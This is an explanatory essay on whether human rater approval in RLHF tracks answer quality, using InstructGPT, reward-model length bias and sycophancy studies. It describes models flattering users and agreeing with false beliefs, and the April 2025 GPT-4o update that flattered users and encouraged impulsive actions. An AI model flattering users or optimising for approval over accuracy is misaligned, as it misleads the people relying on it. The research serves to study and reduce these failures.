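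Kirk and colleagues applied PRISM's ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena and got a noticeably different order. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while some small open models, such as Zephyr 7B, did better. Arena's users asked more about coding and practical tasks, whereas PRISM had encouraged people to talk about values and controversies. The GPT models' refusals probably hurt their ranking in PRISM, where participants gave refusals low scores. Because the topics differed as well as the voters, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voters.

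Petrova and colleagues also criticise the site for collecting votes after very little interaction, and cite evidence that developers have distorted its rankings by privately testing models before release. Those problems would remain even if the voters were perfectly representative.

OpenAI has since consulted a wider public. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the US. Participants saw prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and ranked four answers to each. Three of the answers reflected different opinions about how a model should respond, which partly avoids the problem of answers that are too alike.

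The company compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty.

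OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preferences, so its agreement with participants isn't due only to the rules. The company chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and decided which suggestions to adopt. It reports average agreement of 80% but no breakdown by demographic group, so readers can't tell whether some groups agreed much less often.

A follow-up in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one group's standards carried over to another. The researchers scored new answers against criteria that the first participants had written or rated for each prompt, such as whether an answer about a universal basic income gives arguments on both sides. They then showed the answers to 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the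 time.

New people's choices were therefore about as predictable as those of the people who had supplied the criteria. InstructGPT's held-out test found something similar, but with a less varied group and less contentious prompts. The criteria predicted individual choices only modestly well, partly because the competing answers were rewrites of one another. They better predicted the group's combined ranking of each set of answers, agreeing with it on about three quarters of the pairs.

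### Which InstructGPT results would survive other raters

The preference for InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 would very probably hold among larger and more varied groups. The studies found that groups differed over values, tone and style, but found no evidence that any group likes a model to respond to a request by writing more requests instead of answering it.

A rough calculation shows why this result is safer than the 73% win rate over the supervised (SFT) model. Suppose GPT-3 failed outright in half of its comparisons with InstructGPT, that the SFT model failed in a tenth, and that InstructGPT won all of these. To reach the reported win rates, it must then have won 70% of the remaining comparisons against each opponent. If new raters also penalised the failures but had different tastes in the other comparisons, the results would be:

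| Opponent | Original raters | Raters with no preference between the other answers | Raters with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| SFT model | 73% | 55% | 37% |

The failure rates are invented because OpenAI did not publish the real ones. But as long as GPT-3 failed much more often than the SFT model, InstructGPT would still beat GPT-3 even among raters with tastes opposite to the original team's, while its lead over the SFT model could disappear or become a loss. Opposite tastes are an extreme case, and nothing in HUMAINE or PRISM-X suggests that a whole population would differ so much.

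The wins over the FLAN and T0 models are somewhere in between. Those models had learned to follow academic instructions, so raters' preference for fuller or friendlier answers may have mattered more than it did in the comparison with GPT-3. The lower rate of invented facts in closed tasks should hold up well, because raters could check answers against the text in the prompt. However, people of any background can miss the same errors.

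Judgments about suitability for a customer assistant, harmful advice and opinionated answers are the least likely to hold in a larger, more varied group. They depend on what people think a model should and shouldn't say, and OpenAI's survey found the most disagreement on this kind of question. Few of the original prompts asked for a moral judgment, so different ratings on these points would barely affect the overall win rate, but they could matter a great deal to someone who uses a model mainly to discuss religion or politics.

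Language could matter more than nationality. OpenAI's raters and the participants in PRISM and HUMAINE all worked in English. A Swedish speaker who couldn't read English would have had little use for InstructGPT's English story about a frog, even if it was well written.

New users would also bring new requests. If more of these were hard factual questions, even raters with the same tastes as the original group might no longer prefer the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3.

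## Whether rater approval tracks quality

Recruiting a wider range of raters can't fix mistakes that most people make. If an answer contains a plausible error about a drug dose, even a representative panel may miss it as easily as OpenAI's 40 contractors would. People may also favour an answer because it sounds confident, is long or agrees with the user.

### Hedging and false premises in InstructGPT

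Ouyang and colleagues published two examples of simple mistakes by the 175B InstructGPT. One is the hedged answer about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. The other is its answer to the question of why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and offered several other theories. It added that no hard evidence supported any of them and that people must decide for themselves why eating socks is important.

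GPT-3 did worse on both prompts. It wrote that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment. A rater could reasonably prefer InstructGPT's flawed answer in both cases.

The InstructGPT paper links the hedging to the instruction that raters reward humility, but suggests that the model accepted false premises because few training prompts contained them. If both explanations are right, better instructions to raters would reduce the hedging, but teaching the model to reject false premises would require new training prompts that contain them. The team thought it could greatly reduce both problems by having people search for prompts that make the model fail.

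The sock answer also shows how an instruction to reward humility can favor a bad answer. InstructGPT's response hedged every theory but not the premise, so a rater looking for signs of humility would have found plenty.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

If raters favour hedged answers, the reward model learns to score them higher, and reinforcement learning then makes them more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics of this process in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but part of their analysis applies to any trait.

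In the simplest case, all hedged answers earn one reward and all direct answers another. If the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and training reaches its optimum, the odds of a hedged answer become:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p$ is how often raters prefer a hedged answer to a direct one, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The formula leaves out InstructGPT's extra training on ordinary text.

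Suppose a fifth of the supervised model's answers hedge (odds of 0.25) and raters prefer the hedged answer 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). With a $\beta$ of 0.2, the odds of hedging grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, so 66% of answers hedge. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the exponent would be 50 and almost every answer would hedge. Real training stops well short of the optimum these figures describe, but the calculation shows how a modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

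Shapira and colleagues also show when this doesn't happen. If the starting model never hedges, training has nothing to amplify. The strength of raters' preferences also matters. Suppose hedged answers win 55% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.28, so the reward model would favour direct answers on average.

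### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer in a particular style, such as cautiously or authoritatively, and collected 1,500 answers. Crowdworkers marked the errors they saw, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

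| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most, even though they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' figures are rough because they sampled only about 60 answers in each of the five styles. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Chance could partly explain the rise from 12.5% to 24.6%, but it would not easily explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

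In another part of the study, one group of crowdworkers rated answers for overall quality while another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also positively correlated (0.68), though good answers may tend to sound more assertive.

OpenAI's instruction to reward humility pushed its raters in the opposite direction. The instruction may have been a sensible correction for people's trust in a confident tone, but gone too far on questions with clear answers, such as the one about the pumpkin.

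Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF could make a model better at convincing people its answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of preferences, then compared rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. They also trained versions without a reward model, scoring each answer only by how close its length was to a target, such as 156 tokens.

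| Preference data | Average tokens, before → after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long answers to questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack, technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, conversation | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences, measured by win rate against the supervised model. But language models simulating human annotators picked the winners, and they may choose long answers more or less often than people would. Only the WebGPT preferences came from paid human raters. The Stack preferences came from upvotes, and RLCD's were generated automatically.

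Length also didn't fully explain which answers won. When Singhal and colleagues chose the longest of eight answers from the supervised model, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although these answers were longer than those of the model trained on the length-only reward. Rewarding length during training had also changed the answers in other ways. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to be more descriptive.

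Raters sometimes prefer longer answers only slightly. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Singhal and colleagues' datasets also favoured longer answers only slightly, but on WebGPT the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. A reward model can therefore turn raters' weak preference into a strong one.

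Removing length bias is difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested. Some developers had curated their training data to stop their models favouring long answers, but this could leave a model that preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. In a controlled test, adjusting the reward along an internal direction that separates long correct answers from short ones reduced both biases without lowering accuracy.

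Correcting for length may also push training towards other shortcuts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that correcting for length left a second bias in place. Its method estimates how strongly each annotator favours a given attribute and removes the part of that preference the annotators share, but someone has to specify the attribute first.

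### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to test whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used those differences to predict which answer the person had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

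They then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that diamonds form from coal, and asks for a comment. The preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a one-line correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

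This was close to a worst case. The researchers told a model to write deceptive arguments, kept the one out of 4,096 that a preference model scored highest, and barred the human raters from looking anything up. The one-line corrections were phrases such as "That seems wrong to me", so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers.

Training on such preferences had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues asked models to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. Models repeated the mistake less often when the Claude 2 preference model picked the best of several answers, but Claude 2 repeated it more often as its reinforcement learning progressed.

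Newer evidence supports a link between sycophancy and later training in general. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the versions with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes supervised fine-tuning, so training on human preferences may not be the only cause.

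Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger sets made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

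They also suggest that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because people may like to see their own misconceptions confirmed. They did not test this. If they are right, InstructGPT's raters had less reason to defend mistakes in the prompts than the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study did, because customers had written the prompts.

Some remedies for sycophancy are simple. Sharma and colleagues made a preference model's choices less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it scored, in effect giving it a more careful prompt. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. Developers would still need a reliable way to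 detect agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving out an objection.

Researchers have mostly decided for themselves what counts as sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this research does not test how people perceive the answers. Some users may see a model's change of answer as politeness or an honest second thought.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

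OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.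 OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither explanation describes an experiment that separates the causes.

Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
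| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The experts had noticed a problem that the company's numbers did not show. But their concerns were vague, and some were more worried about tone and style, so the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight.

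The people in the A/B test were real users with their own requests, but their approval was still a poor guide to quality, probably because praise for a bad plan is pleasant to read and the harm comes later.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to offer users a choice of personalities.

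### Where approval and accuracy agreed in InstructGPT

InstructGPT's raters rewarded more than style. The model they preferred to GPT-3 also invented facts about half as often on tasks that called for using only the supplied text, and it did somewhat better on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could make any other model look good by comparison. On the remaining questions, Ouyang and colleagues still found a significant improvement, though it was a couple of percentage points smaller.

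Raters sometimes preferred the less accurate model. They preferred InstructGPT to the supervised (SFT) models, even though the SFT models invented fewer facts. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size, although the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than the 1.3B GPT-3.

The count of invented facts is also not fully independent of the quality scores, because the same raters produced both. Hosking and colleagues found that one judgment can affect the other. They included answers written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, which may have made InstructGPT's raters more likely to tag GPT-3's answers as containing invented facts.

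That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in closed tasks raters could check answers against the source text. Answers to open factual questions, which made up about 12% of customers' prompts, take research to check, so raters' approval is weaker evidence of accuracy there than in closed tasks.

### Polished answers to vague requests

Raters can't look up what a customer intended. Suppose a customer pastes in an email and types "Make this better", wanting it shorter. InstructGPT makes it longer and friendlier, and GPT-3 continues with an imaginary reply from the recipient. A rater would sensibly choose InstructGPT's version, but the customer would have to try again with a clearer prompt, such as "Cut this to three sentences".

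A preference for long, confident answers makes this worse, because a wrong guess can look impressive. Asking "Do you want it shorter or friendlier?" might help the customer more than guessing but lose the comparison, since the customer never replies. Similarly, if the user in the sock prompt had meant to type "snacks", one short question would have been more useful than a paragraph of theories.

Suppose 100 customers send vague requests. InstructGPT gives 60 of them what they want and the other 40 something fluent but unwanted, while GPT-3 produces nothing usable. Raters who can't tell which responses the customers wanted would prefer InstructGPT's all 100 times. That 100% win rate would suggest that nobody needed to write a more careful prompt, even though 40 customers still did.
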